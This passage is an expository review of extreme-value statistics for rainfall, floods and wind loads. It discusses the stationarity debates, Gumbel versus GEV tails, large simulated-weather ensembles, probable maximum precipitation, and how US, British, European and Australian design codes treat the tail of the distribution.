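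Zhang and colleagues tried to do better without using the 2021 data. They fitted one model to summer maxima from 438 stations between 1950 and 2020, with greenhouse gases, drought, El Niño and urbanisation as explanatory variables. The model also accounts for a single heatwave affecting many stations at once. Its median estimates of the upper limit were above the 2021 temperatures at more than 96 percent of stations. This improves on a probability of zero, but the test is weak because any model with a high enough limit would pass, even if its probabilities below the limit were wrong. The researchers also built the model knowing what had happened in 2021.

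### Is stationarity dead?

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued in *Stationarity is dead* that climate change had made stationarity a poor default assumption for water planning. Engineers had designed dams and drains assuming that rivers vary within fixed bounds that can be learned from past records.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". Part of their argument is that a stationary process can change a great deal, as long as the probabilities that govern it stay fixed. For example, if yearly flows vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 3, and the mean itself varies at random with a standard deviation of 4, the series is stationary with a standard deviation of 5. In their view, an analyst may call a process nonstationary only if she can write its statistics as a known function of time,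 as she might for a catchment whose urban area is growing at a recorded rate. A change she can't predict belongs in the random part of the model, where it widens the uncertainty.

They argue on practical grounds that a trend adds parameters to the model. If the trend is real and will continue, including it reduces the bias of the estimate but increases its variance. If the trend comes from an unreliable projection, including it can increase both bias and variance.

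Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested this concern on three American rivers that earlier studies had used to illustrate nonstationary methods. They added confidence intervals to the published estimates and found that, when no known physical mechanism determined the form of the trend, the extra uncertainty could cancel any improvement in the estimated flood levels. In such cases, they recommend keeping a stationary model with intervals wide enough to allow for long-term persistence. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, similarly suggest that a simple model with known flaws may be better than a sophisticated one whose relation to reality is unclear.

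In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues accepted much of this. They agreed that every model needs a stationary random part and that trends increase the variance, and they had never proposed finding climate trends from a single river's record. They worried mainly about missing a real trend. There are strong physical reasons to expect the water cycle to change, even where natural variability still hides the changes. They also conceded that nobody had yet found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

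The worry is reasonable for our rain gauge. Suppose the location parameter of its annual maxima rises by 0.2 mm a year. The 10 mm rise over 50 years multiplies the chance of exceeding any high level by 1.9. With σ = 15.6 mm, the slope estimated from 50 independent years has a standard error of 0.15 mm a year, so a test at the 5 percent level detects the trend only about a quarter of the time.

The same numbers help decide when to include a trend. Ignoring a slope β gives an error of β times the number of years from the middle of the record to the forecast date. Estimating the slope gives an error of its standard error times the same number of years. Including the trend therefore reduces the mean squared error whenever the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate. A significance test requires an estimate about twice the standard error, so waiting for significance will exclude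 some trends that would have improved the design.

This calculation favours Milly and colleagues, but it assumes that the trend is linear and will continue, and Serinaldi and Kilsby doubt that anyone can know this from a river's record alone. Long-term persistence also makes the true standard error larger than 0.15. The case for a time-varying model is therefore good where physics predicts the direction and rough size of the change, as it does for heat and sea level. It is much weaker for a river where the only evidence of change is a trend line fitted to 50 floods.

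### Return periods when the distribution drifts

Under stationarity, a 100-year level has a 1 percent chance of exceedance every year and an average wait of 100 years. With a trend, a level that has a 1 percent chance of exceedance this year generally no longer has an average wait of 100 years. One option is to calculate a separate level for each year that has a 1 percent chance of exceedance in that year, which Katz and colleagues call an "effective" design value. This value is easy to interpret, but engineers can't rebuild a dam every year to match it.

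Another option is to define the return period as the average wait from today. Let p_j be the probability of exceedance j years from now. The mean wait is the sum, over every i from zero upwards, of the probability that the first i years pass without an exceedance. Calvani and Perona (2026), in *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, give this formula as

T = Σ (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1) … (1 − p_(i−1))

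where the term for i = 0 is 1. If every p_j equals p, the sum is 1/p, the usual return period.

At our gauge, today's 100-year level is 123 mm. If the location parameter rises by 0.2 mm a year indefinitely, the mean wait for a day above 123 mm is about 55 years. If it falls by 0.2 mm a year, the yearly probabilities shrink so quickly that there is a 45 percent chance of never exceeding 123 mm again, and the mean wait is infinite. A return period defined as the mean wait therefore depends on the trend centuries from now, which is irrelevant to a structure with a 50-year life.

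Calvani and Perona avoid some of this difficulty by calculating how large a trend can be before the ordinary formula becomes misleading. They limit how much the return period can change over a chosen time span, then derive the largest trends in the GEV parameters that stay within this limit. For the best parameters they tested, the ordinary formula then differs from the full sum by about 5 percent.

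For design, the risk over the structure's lifetime is more useful, because it needs the trend only for those years:

R = 1 − (1 − p_0)(1 − p_1) … (1 − p_(L−1))

With the rising trend, the chance of exceeding 123 mm at least once in the next 50 years is 50 percent, compared with 39.5 percent if nothing changes. Raising the design level by 5 mm, to 128 mm, brings the risk back to 39.5 percent. This adjustment is smaller than the uncertainty, since the standard error of the slope alone amounts to about 8 mm by the middle of the structure's life.

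## Do rainfall and floods follow the Gumbel law?

For decades most hydrologists assumed that they did. Koutsoyiannis (2004), in *Exploration of long records of extreme rainfall and design rainfall inferences*, called the Gumbel law the prevailing model in practice. Most hydrology textbooks did not mention the Fréchet type, and most studies of extreme rainfall adopted the Gumbel law automatically. Large surveys of rain gauges have since found that annual maxima usually have a positive shape parameter, although recent simulations cast doubt on how far into the tail that shape continues.

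### Why hydrologists chose it

Some of the reasons Koutsoyiannis lists are practical. The Gumbel law has only two parameters, which an engineer can calculate by hand, and a short record determines two parameters much better than three. The fitted law is also a straight line on Gumbel paper, whereas a GEV gives a straight line only if the analyst fixes ξ in advance and changes the axis to match. Many institutions recommended or even required the Gumbel law.

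The theoretical reason was that the usual models for daily rain, the gamma and Weibull distributions, are in the Gumbel domain of attraction. But hydrologists had chosen these models on empirical grounds alone.

The choice between the Gumbel law and a GEV with positive ξ hardly matters for small works such as urban drains. Engineers design these for return periods of 5 to 10 years, and a few decades of observed maxima are enough to estimate the design levels without any fitted law. Koutsoyiannis found little difference between the two below a return period of about 50 years. The difference can be much larger at the long return periods used for dam spillways. In Athens, where 143 annual maxima give ξ = 0.17 by L-moments, the Gumbel estimate of the 20,000-year daily rainfall is half the GEV estimate.

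### The 169 longest records

A heavy tail is often hard to detect in short records, so Koutsoyiannis collected data from gauges with at least 100 years of records. He found 169 in Europe and the United States, with 18,065 annual maxima in total. The longest record, from Florence, has 154 maxima. He fitted a GEV to each gauge's maxima by L-moments, and 92 percent of the shape estimates were positive. The 169 estimates averaged 0.103 and ranged from −0.08 to 0.37.

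This range could reflect real differences between climates or just chance. To find out, he generated 169 artificial records of the same lengths, all with ξ = 0.103. Estimates of ξ from these records varied almost as much as those from the real records, so he treated ξ as the same at all the gauges. He then divided each record by its mean and merged them into one.

Even with 18,065 values, the estimate of the common shape parameter depended on the fitting method. Maximum likelihood gave 0.093, L-moments 0.104 and the method of moments 0.126. All three fitted curves fell below the data at return periods above 500 years. A least-squares fit that gave more weight to the highest values matched them better and gave 0.148, the source of his recommended value of 0.15.

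That choice is cautious, but the evidence for it is weak. A record of 18,065 years should contain only about 36 values above the 500-year level, and a storm that hits several gauges counts several times. The methods also disagree, which suggests that no single GEV fits the whole range. Koutsoyiannis acknowledges this and recommends 0.10 when only return periods of 5 to 10 years matter. The evidence against ξ = 0 is much stronger. If the Gumbel law held at every gauge, about half of the estimates of ξ would be negative, but only 8 percent were.

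### The survey of 15,137 records

Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2013), in *The battle of extreme value distributions*, repeated the test on a far larger scale. They took daily rainfall from a global archive and kept stations with at least 50 years of data, less than 20 percent of values missing, and very few values flagged as suspect. This left 15,137 records, each with 40 to 163 annual maxima.

Missing days are a problem because the wettest day of the year may be among them. Discarding every incomplete year wastes data, but keeping them all biases the maxima downwards. In their survey, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis dropped a year's maximum only if at least a third of that year's readings were missing and the maximum was among the lowest 40 percent for that station. To check this rule, they deleted values at random from 1,003 nearly complete records. The rule reproduced the statistics of the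 true maxima better than either alternative.

About 80 percent of the records fell on the Fréchet side of the Gumbel law and 20 percent on the reversed Weibull side. The share on the Fréchet side was higher for longer records, and so was the average shape:

| Length of record | Number of records | Positive ξ | Mean ξ | Standard deviation of ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 years | 1,161 | 71.8% | 0.077 | 0.141 |
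| 61–70 years | 3,972 | 77.8% | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| 81–90 years | 1,134 | 85.0% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| 101–110 years | 1,132 | 88.1% | 0.110 | 0.096 |
| 121 years or more | 480 | 91.0% | 0.116 | 0.088 |

These groups contain different stations, so length may not be the only cause. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis therefore took the 5,049 records of at least 80 years and cut them into pieces of equal length, from 10 years up to 115. The mean estimate for pieces of L years closely followed the curve

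mean ξ = 0.114 − 0.69 L^(−0.98)

This gives 0.077 for 20 years and 0.099 for 50 years, and it approaches 0.114 as L grows. The shortfalls from 0.114 are close to the known bias of L-moment estimates from short records. The curve gives about 0.098 for 45-year pieces, well above the 0.077 that the survey found for stations with only 40 to 50 years of data. Part of the rise in the table therefore probably comes from the location or quality of the long records rather than their length.

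A similar curve for the standard deviation levels off at 0.045. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis conclude that the true shapes are roughly normally distributed around 0.114, with 99 percent of them between 0 and 0.23. When they simulated 15,137 records with shapes drawn from this distribution, the estimated shapes had a mean of 0.104 and a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.092 and 0.12 in the real data. Samples simulated from the Gumbel law never reached the high L-skewness of many real records.

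The survey also gives a formula that corrects the shape estimated from a single record for the record's length. For 50 years of data, it pulls estimates strongly towards 0.114. An estimate of zero becomes 0.08, and the corrected value is negative only if the original was below about −0.22. The corrected world map has no region with a negative average, but the formula would make such regions rare on the map even if they existed. The survey is very good evidence that the shape is typically positive, but much weaker evidence that it is positive at every site.

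Their rule is never to use a negative shape parameter ξ for daily rainfall. If the data suggest one, they would use the Gumbel law or, for more safety, a GEV distribution with ξ = 0.114.

### A positive shape from a Gumbel-domain parent

A positive ξ in annual maxima does not prove that daily rainfall has a power-law tail. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis showed this by calculating the exact distribution of the annual maximum for a typical station. The median station in their data is dry on 76 percent of days, which leaves about 87 wet days a year, and the median for average rainfall on a wet day is about 10 mm.

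They matched two parent distributions to these statistics, one with a power-law tail and the other a generalised gamma distribution. The generalised gamma's tail falls roughly like exp(−x^0.54) once x is suitably scaled, so its maxima eventually approach the Gumbel law. They raised each distribution function to the power 87, then fitted a GEV and a Gumbel law to each result by matching L-moments. For the generalised gamma parent, the fitted GEV has a shape parameter of 0.10, almost exactly the survey's value for real records.

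The GEV gives a 1,000-year level of 251 mm, close to the exact value, while the Gumbel law gives only 208 mm. At 10,000 years, the exact level is roughly 330 mm, compared with 350 mm from the GEV and 257 mm from the Gumbel law. Convergence is so slow that the Gumbel law was still a poor fit for the maximum of ten million wet days.

This is the penultimate effect described earlier, now with realistic numbers. With this parent, the GEV's error keeps growing beyond 10,000 years.

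### Thresholds and record length

In *Rainfall extremes*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2014) tried to reconcile these results with studies that had found exponential or even bounded tails. They analysed exceedances for each season instead of annual maxima, and varied the threshold and the record length separately.

For the threshold analysis, they used 1,898 stations with data from 1970 to 2011. At the highest thresholds, the GPD shape estimates varied widely around zero, which would suggest an exponential tail. As they lowered the threshold, the estimates varied less and their average rose. A method that combines many thresholds gave an average shape close to 0.2, with almost no negative values. But the GPD fitted worse at low thresholds, and rainfall on all wet days looked more like a Weibull distribution, whose tail can look heavy even though its maxima approach the Gumbel law.

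To test the effect of record length, they fixed the threshold at the level exceeded on 2 percent of days and used 113 stations with data from 1900 to 2011. The average estimated shape parameter rose with record length, towards limits that ranged from 0.06 in winter to 0.10 in spring. Simulations reproduced the estimates from short records when the true shape parameters varied around these limits, but not when they varied around zero.

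These limits are a little below 0.114. After correction for record length, many stations still had negative shapes, especially in northern Europe, but at most 16 of the 1,898 were significantly below zero in any season. That is fewer than chance would produce if every true shape were zero.

Serinaldi and Kilsby offer two explanations for the apparent heavy tail. The sample may mix extreme and ordinary rain, or the parent distribution may change slowly over time, which thickens the tail as in Koutsoyiannis's simulations. They favour the second because they used a high threshold, which limits the mixing. But they have too little data to confirm this. Over the 42 years, each season has only about 19 days in total above the highest threshold they tried. If the estimate of the shape ξ falls as the threshold rises, the tail may be lighter there, or maximum likelihood may be underestimating ξ because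 the sample is small. Distinguishing between these would take thousands of years of rainfall records.

### Ten thousand simulated years

Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, generated such a series with ACE2, a machine-learned emulator that simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps. ACE2 was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Twelve runs produced 10,560 years of weather, and each run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor.

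For every grid cell in the contiguous United States, they fitted a GEV to the annual maxima and a threshold model at ten thresholds. The emulator had simulated enough years that they could compare the fitted 1,000-year and 10,000-year rainfall with the values it produced.

Fitting the GEV to annual maxima gave rainfall return levels that were far too high at both return periods, particularly in the wettest cells, but caused no such bias for temperature. The threshold model agreed closely with the simulated values when the threshold left 499 exceedances or fewer. At that threshold, 56 percent of the shape estimates were negative, whereas lower thresholds gave more positive estimates. A GEV fitted to the maxima of blocks of five years or longer gave much the same results as the high thresholds, so the error came from the one-year blocks and not from the GEV.

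The comparison at 1,000 years is more convincing, since each cell should have about ten or eleven years above that level. The comparison at 10,000 years depends on the one or two highest values in each cell. It is informative only because there are many cells, although neighbouring cells share storms and so are not independent.

The 56 percent figure is compatible with a tail that is close to exponential and doesn't show that rainfall has an upper limit. With 499 exceedances, an estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.045. If the true shape were zero everywhere, about half of the estimates would be negative by chance.

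If the result holds for real weather, the positive shape parameters in the gauge surveys describe annual maxima but not the far tail. Extrapolating them to 10,000 years would then give design values that are too high, which is safe but expensive. The result would not justify the usual Gumbel fit, because Paciorek and Cooley did not test one, and the example with 87 wet days shows that such a fit can be far too low even when the parent distribution is in the Gumbel domain.

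Hydrologists also couldn't apply this remedy at a single gauge. With 499 exceedances in 10,560 years, rain passes the threshold about once every 21 years, so a 100-year record would contain about five exceedances, too few to estimate the shape of the tail. Hydrologists would have to use simulations or combine records from many gauges.

There are good reasons not to rely on the emulator for this yet. Paciorek and Cooley point out that its rain may have a lighter tail than real rain, and they did not try to validate it for extremes. It averages rain over cells about 100 kilometres across, whereas a gauge measures a single point and can catch the centre of a violent thunderstorm. It is also known to smooth weather patterns too much. Its sea temperatures and other inputs repeat those of 2001 to 2022, so the simulation may miss conditions outside that period.

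The emulator learned from 65 years of weather and produced storms larger than any in that record, but that doesn't show that it produces them at the right rate. It extrapolates with a neural network, which is harder to inspect than the curve a statistician would use.

Paciorek and Cooley cite a 2020 study by Ben Alaya and colleagues that used 1,750 years of output from a regional climate model. It also found that the estimated shape parameter fell as the blocks became longer, and that annual maxima gave biased estimates. The two models could share a fault, but their agreement makes it less likely that the result comes only from ACE2. For return levels up to a few hundred years, the gauge surveys are still the better guide because they measure real rain.

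### How the United States and Britain estimate floods

Floods need not follow the same law as the rain that causes them, because wet soil, snowmelt and the shape of the river channel also affect the peak flow. Huet and Prosdocimi write that positive shape parameters are generally expected for floods too, but data from a single river are rarely enough to tell. After they removed unusually low years, the estimates for their four British stations were 0.02, 0.30, 0.19 and −0.07, with standard errors between 0.09 and 0.18. Only one of these is more than two standard errors from zero. National guidelines therefore prescribe a distribution instead of letting each engineer choose one, and neither the American nor the British guidelines prescribe the Gumbel law.

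US federal agencies adopted the log-Pearson III distribution in 1967, mainly so that different agencies working on the same river would reach the same answer. The current guidelines, known as Bulletin 17C, date from 2018 and keep it. The logarithm of the annual peak flow Q follows a Pearson III distribution, which is a gamma distribution shifted along the axis and, if its skewness is negative, reversed. The T-year flood satisfies

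log Q_T = m + K s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and the factor K depends on T and on their skewness g.

The skewness determines the tail. If g is positive, the logarithm has a roughly exponential tail, so Q has a power-law tail with ξ = sg/2 when s is in natural logarithms. If g is zero, Q is lognormal and ξ is zero. If g is negative, Q has an upper limit. The following floods, in cubic metres per second, are for a river with s = 0.5 and a geometric mean peak flow of 500:

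| Skewness of the logarithms | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1,430 | 1,900 |
| 0 | 1,600 | 2,340 |
| 0.3 | 1,780 | 2,910 |

With 50 years of data, an estimate of the skewness has a standard error of about 0.34, so one river's record isn't enough to distinguish between these rows. Bulletin 17C therefore combines the river's own skewness with a regional value, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. It also uses information about floods from before the gauge was installed. Huet and Prosdocimi warn that the bulletin's test for unusually low floods can remove up to half of an already short record.

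In Britain, the *Flood Studies Report* of 1975 recommended the GEV, with a standard curve for each region. Its successor, the *Flood Estimation Handbook* of 1999, replaced the GEV with the generalised logistic distribution, partly because the new distribution fitted British floods better and was less likely to imply an upper limit. With z = (x − μ)/σ, its distribution function is

F(x) = 1/(1 + [1 + ξz]^(−1/ξ))

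The generalised logistic distribution behaves like a GEV with the same ξ far out in the tail, although it is not one of the limit laws for maxima. Its L-skewness equals ξ. Fitting a GEV to annual floods with an L-skewness of 0.170 gives the Gumbel law, but fitting a generalised logistic to the same floods gives a power-law tail with ξ = 0.17.

The choice of distribution can have a large effect on design floods. For the river with Gumbel parameters μ = 500 and σ = 100 cubic metres per second, the Gumbel law puts the 100-year flood at 960 and the 1,000-year flood at 1,191. A generalised logistic distribution with the same first three L-moments gives 999 and 1,407. Fifty annual floods could hardly show which distribution is right, so the difference at 1,000 years comes mostly from which one the guidelines choose.

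The *Handbook* also changed how engineers use data from other rivers. The 1975 report had grouped rivers by region, but neighbouring rivers can behave very differently if one drains chalk and the other clay. In the newer method, the engineer selects a group of gauged catchments for each site, from anywhere in the country, that resemble it in properties such as area and average rainfall. She divides each flood record by its median, averages the group's L-moment ratios with more weight on the most similar catchments, and fits one *growth curve*. She then multiplies the curve by the median flood at the site.

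Later guidance sets a target of about 500 years of data in each group. As with pooled rain gauges, such a group provides less information than 500 independent years would, because sites share storms and differ from one another. Pooling still improves the estimate of the shape far more than a better fit to a single record could.

### Probable maximum precipitation

American engineers have long tried to avoid probabilities when designing the most critical structures, such as large dams and nuclear power plants. They design for the *probable maximum precipitation* (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest rainfall physically possible over a given area and duration. Paciorek and Cooley explain that to estimate it, analysts start from a catalogue of the largest storms on record, move each storm to places where it could plausibly have occurred, increase its moisture to the maximum they consider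 possible, and adjust for mountains.

The estimate of maximum possible rainfall depends on which storms are in the catalogue and how far the analyst is willing to move them. Hershfield's simpler statistical method makes this weakness easy to see. He examined about 95,000 station-years of annual maxima from 2,645 stations. No maximum exceeded its station's mean by more than about 15 standard deviations, so he took the mean plus 15 standard deviations as the maximum possible rainfall.

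Koutsoyiannis reports that the same data follow a GEV with ξ = 0.13. Under that law, a value 15 standard deviations above the mean has a return period of about 60,000 years. A data set of 95,000 station-years should contain one or two such values, so Hershfield's figure looks more like the record for a data set of that size than a physical limit. A larger data set would probably have given a higher figure. Under the Gumbel law, the return period would be about 400 million years, so the value would have looked like an upper limit.

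The same contrast appears in Athens, where the estimated PMP is 424 mm in a day. The GEV fits give this a return period between 37,000 and 300,000 years, depending on the fitting method, while the Gumbel law gives 40 billion years. For the United States, the National Research Council estimated in 1994 that official PMP values had return periods between 100,000 and a billion years. If that is right, one dam that meets the PMP standard could be 10,000 times as likely as another to face a worse storm.

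In 2024, the US National Academies proposed no longer defining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as a physical maximum. Their new definition, quoted by Paciorek and Cooley, is a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" for a particular place, area, duration and climate period. The Academies recommended estimating the PMP by applying extreme-value methods to very large sets of climate-model simulations, and expected this approach to take years to develop. Paciorek and Cooley designed their study partly to test the approach.

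The new definition is an improvement because it treats every design as carrying some risk and lets engineers compare that risk between sites. It also makes the PMP depend explicitly on the tail of a distribution. Paciorek and Cooley found that 10,560 simulated years usually gave the 100,000-year rainfall with a standard error below 15 percent. An estimate of 20 centimetres would then have an interval of roughly 14 to 26 centimetres. That interval covers only sampling error and excludes any error in the emulator's weather.

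### Klemeš's objection

In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I*, Vít Klemeš (2000) disputed the claim that increasingly refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more credible than those produced by the empirical methods of 50 years earlier, when engineers plotted the observed floods and extended the curve by eye. In a passage that Koutsoyiannis quotes, Klemeš called the modern distributions "no more, and quite likely less, valid" for estimating rare events.

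In *Keeping Techniques, Methods and Models in Perspective* (1999), Klemeš recalls a listener in Prague who asked why he now attacked statistical methods that he had pioneered in Czechoslovakia for designing reservoirs. He answered that he had been doing engineering then and was lecturing on hydrology now. The audience laughed, but he was serious. An engineer may need a conventional formula to reach a decision, even if it doesn't describe how rivers behave.

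He mainly argued that a fitted distribution only interpolates between observations unless it represents the processes that cause floods. *Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* calls such a formula potentially "an extremely unreliable and dangerous tool" for extrapolation. He also objected to L-moments, which their admirers praise for responding less to rare extremes, because he considered those extremes the most important information in the record.

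In *Forecasting Return Time of Extreme Precipitation by Large Deviation Theory*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted several distributions to the wettest 5 percent of wet days in a climate model. The Landau distribution, which comes from particle physics, met their criterion for a good fit at 93 percent of locations, compared with 76 percent for conventional extreme-value distributions. But its tail falls like 1/x, which corresponds to ξ = 1 and an infinite mean. Far enough out, the 10,000-year rainfall would be ten times the 1,000-year rainfall. A distribution can meet the criterion and still predict absurd extremes, because the criterion compares the curves mainly where the data are.

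The British hydrologist Duncan Reed (2002) replied to Klemeš in *Discussion of “Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions, I and II”*, citing the *Flood Estimation Handbook* and the literature on regional frequency analysis. Pooling records from many rivers answers part of the objection because it adds observations, not just mathematics. The records of a large group of rivers will include floods that most of those rivers have never had. By combining long records, hydrologists also discovered how badly the Gumbel law underestimates extreme rainfall, which no one could have established by extending curves by eye at one gauge after another. But pooling can't supply a type of flood that no river in the group has recorded.

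The emulator study supports both sides. According to Serinaldi and Kilsby, Klemeš argued that the main body of the data, not the tail, determines the fitted shape. This seems to have happened when Paciorek and Cooley fitted a GEV to 10,560 annual maxima. The data included the largest simulated storms, but the far more numerous ordinary years dominated the fit, and the curve missed the tail. Raising the threshold corrected the error, as extreme-value theory predicts, but doing so required a hundred times more data than the best rain gauges have.

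## How do engineers use extreme-value laws for loads and strength?

A structure fails if the largest load in its lifetime exceeds its strength. Engineers therefore need the distribution of the maximum load over 50 or 100 years. For brittle materials, they also need the distribution of the minimum strength, because the whole piece breaks when its weakest spot fails.

### From annual gusts to a failure probability

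Suppose the highest gust of the year at a building site follows a Gumbel law with μ = 25 and σ = 3 metres per second. Over 50 years the location rises by σ log 50, to 36.7, and the scale stays at 3. The chance that the largest gust in 50 years exceeds v is then

1 − exp(−e^(−(v − 36.7)/3))

An engineer can choose an acceptable risk and solve for the gust speed v. Over 50 years, a 5 percent risk gives a design gust of 45.6 m/s, and a 1 percent risk gives 50.5 m/s. She can also start from the building's strength and calculate the risk. If the building fails in any gust above 55 m/s, its failure probability over 50 years is 0.23 percent.

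In practice nobody knows the strength exactly, since steel, concrete and workmanship all vary. If f(r) is the probability density of the strength, measured as the gust speed r that the building can just survive, she averages over all possible strengths:

P(failure) = ∫ P(largest gust > r) f(r) dr

For a normally distributed strength with mean m and standard deviation s, and a small failure probability, this is approximately

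exp(−(m − 36.7)/3 + s²/(2 × 3²))

With m = 55 and s = 4, the failure probability is about 0.54 percent, more than twice the probability for a known strength of 55. According to Britto and Bean, the US standard's target for an ordinary building is a 0.13 percent chance of failure from excess load in 50 years. To meet that target, our building would need a mean strength of about 59 m/s.

The shape of the tail is the riskiest assumption in this calculation. Here is the chance of a gust above 55 m/s in 50 years, with the same μ and σ but different shapes:

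| Shape ξ | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |

With ξ = −0.1, the upper limit is exactly 55 m/s, so the building can never fail. Fifty annual maxima are too few to distinguish between these three shapes.

Most engineers follow a code instead of doing this calculation for each building. The code traditionally specifies a 50-year load and a *load factor* to multiply it by. Wind load is roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed, so a load factor of 1.5 raises the design speed by √1.5, or 22 percent. The people who write the codes have to decide how rare the resulting load is, and they have disagreed about the tail of the distribution for decades.

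### Speed or pressure?

An analyst can fit a Gumbel law to annual maximum wind speeds and square the speed it predicts, or fit the law to the squared speeds, which are proportional to wind pressure. Simiu, Heckert and colleagues (2001), in *Extreme wind load estimates based on Gumbel distribution of dynamic pressures*, report a simulation with 1,000 samples of 50 annual maximum speeds, drawn from a Gumbel law with a mean of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 4.5 m/s. Fitting the squared speeds gave lower loads than squaring the predicted speeds, by 7 percent at a return period of 100 years, 15 percent at 1,000 years and 22 percent at 10,000 years.

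The British engineer Nicholas Cook argued for pressure in 1982. He found that hourly wind speeds approximately follow a Rayleigh distribution, whose tail is

1 − F(v) = exp(−v²/(2s²))

If a speed has the tail exp(−(v/s)²), its square has an exactly exponential tail, so the Gumbel law suits the maxima of the squared speeds very well. A Gumbel law fitted to the speeds themselves overestimates rare loads. If the tail is exp(−(v/s)^k) instead, the Gumbel law should be fitted to v^k for the same reason.

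Simiu and colleagues object that most hourly winds are light breezes with different causes from storms, and they compare the method to inferring adults' heights from a kindergarten class. They also fitted ten distributions to two years of hourly data from each of seven US weather stations, and the Rayleigh distribution did not fit best at any station. This weakens Cook's case but doesn't refute it, because his argument depends only on the upper tail of the wind speeds.

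van den Brink and Können (2009), in *Estimating 10000-year return values from short time series*, tested the idea on the extremes directly. Take a record of n years, fit a law to it, and let T be the fitted return period of the highest value. If the fit is right, log(T/n) approximately follows the standard Gumbel law, whatever the parent distribution. One record gives only one such value, but many independent records together reveal whether the fitted law extrapolates too high or too low. This makes the test more relevant to design than an ordinary goodness-of-fit test.

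They applied it to 44 years of Northern Hemisphere winds from a reconstruction of past weather. At each grid point they estimated k from the strongest 36 percent of winds and fitted a Gumbel law to the annual maxima of v^k. The results agreed with the theory except in the tropics, where the method failed because cyclones form a second population of extreme winds. This is good support for Cook's approach in temperate climates, although such reconstructions smooth out the short, local gusts that damage buildings.

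### Does the wind have an upper limit?

The US standard of 1972 assumed that wind speeds follow the Fréchet law, but a large study in 1976 found that the Gumbel law fitted better. In *Extreme Wind Distribution Tails*, a 1995 report that became a journal paper in 1996, Simiu and Heckert argued for going a step further, to the reversed Weibull law. They considered it a physical fact that wind speeds are bounded, and wanted a law with an upper limit.

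They used daily maximum speeds from 44 US stations outside the hurricane zone, with 15 to 26 years of data each. To make the values nearly independent, they kept one maximum from each period of about four days, then estimated ξ from exceedances at many thresholds. The estimates were negative at most stations and averaged around −0.2 to −0.25. Annual maxima from 115 stations also pointed to a negative ξ. A technical note from NIST (1996), the US standards institute where both worked, reported similar support for the bounded law in hurricane winds.

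The choice of law changes how safe a building appears, as Simiu and Heckert's example of Denver shows. A Gumbel fit put the 50-year wind speed at 27.9 m/s. The load factor of 1.3 in the 1993 US standard raises this to 31.8 m/s, which has a return period of only about 500 years. A building that could withstand no more than that would have a 9.5 percent chance of meeting a stronger wind in 50 years. With ξ = −0.2 and a 50-year speed of 26.8 m/s, they calculated an upper limit of 29.0 m/s, so under this law the factored speed of 30.6 m/s would never occur.

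They made an arithmetic mistake in using a scale of 2.5 m/s, because their own 50-year speed requires 2.9 m/s. With the correct scale, the upper limit is 31.1 m/s, and the factored speed has a return period of about two million years instead of being impossible to exceed. Their conclusion still holds, but an error of 0.4 m/s in one parameter, far smaller than the sampling error, was enough to cause this difference.

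Denver already had another safeguard. The standard specified a 50-year speed of 35.8 m/s, well above the estimate from the data. This made the effective load factor 2.14 and the return period about 80,000 years, even under the Gumbel law.

Simiu and Heckert also argue indirectly that the Gumbel law's tail is too long. Calculations that use the law give unrealistically high probabilities that buildings will fail in wind, which suggests that it overestimates extreme winds. But the probabilities may also be too high because the calculations underestimate the strength of buildings.

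In *Reliability of Extreme Wind Speeds Predicted by Extreme-Value Analysis*, Cook (2023) rejects the bounded law. He argues that no physical constraint supports the particular limits these fits produce, and that a better fit within the data gives no information about the tail beyond it. In his simulations, the GEV and GPD always predicted extreme winds less reliably than penultimate methods based on the Gumbel law, and the gap grew with the return period.

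The penultimate approximation shows how unbounded winds could produce Simiu and Heckert's estimates. For Rayleigh speeds, the slope h' at the level that a fraction q of independent values exceeds is

−1/(2 log(1/q))

This is −0.11 for q = 1 percent and −0.22 for q = 10 percent. The estimation method adds a further bias of about −0.05, according to simulations that Simiu and Heckert cite. An average estimate of −0.2 is therefore compatible with a parent distribution that has no upper limit. Winds may well be bounded, as Simiu and Heckert say, but the fitted limit may be far from the physical one.

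Simiu and colleagues later compared the two proposals on annual maximum wind speeds from 100 stations. At 88 of them, a bounded reversed Weibull law fitted the speeds better than a Gumbel law fitted the squared speeds. The reversed Weibull law has an advantage in this comparison because it has an extra parameter to adjust, and Simiu and colleagues concede that many of the differences were very small. They did not recommend the reversed Weibull law for codes at that time.

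Errors in the data also affect the estimates. Two official records for Dayton, Ohio, gave wind speeds of 61 and 86 miles per hour for the same day in February 1967. Simiu and Heckert found that correcting such errors at 14 stations changed some estimated return levels considerably, but the estimates of ξ much less.

### What the codes assume

The European wind standard, EN 1991-1-4, follows Cook. Its formula for converting the 50-year wind speed to other return periods is a Gumbel law for the squared speed, with a recommended ratio of scale to location of 0.2. In the United States, the commentary to the 2010 edition of ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads, gives a formula for places outside the hurricane zone:

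v_T = v_50 × (0.36 + 0.1 log(12T))

The speed rises by the same amount each time T is multiplied by ten, as it does under a Gumbel law for the speed itself. The Australian standard uses a bounded law. For most of the country away from the cyclone coasts, it gives the gust speed as 67 − 41T^(−0.1) metres per second, so ξ is −0.1 and the upper limit is 67 metres per second.

The three formulas give the following wind pressures, as multiples of the 50-year pressure:

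| Return period | Europe | Australia | United States, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
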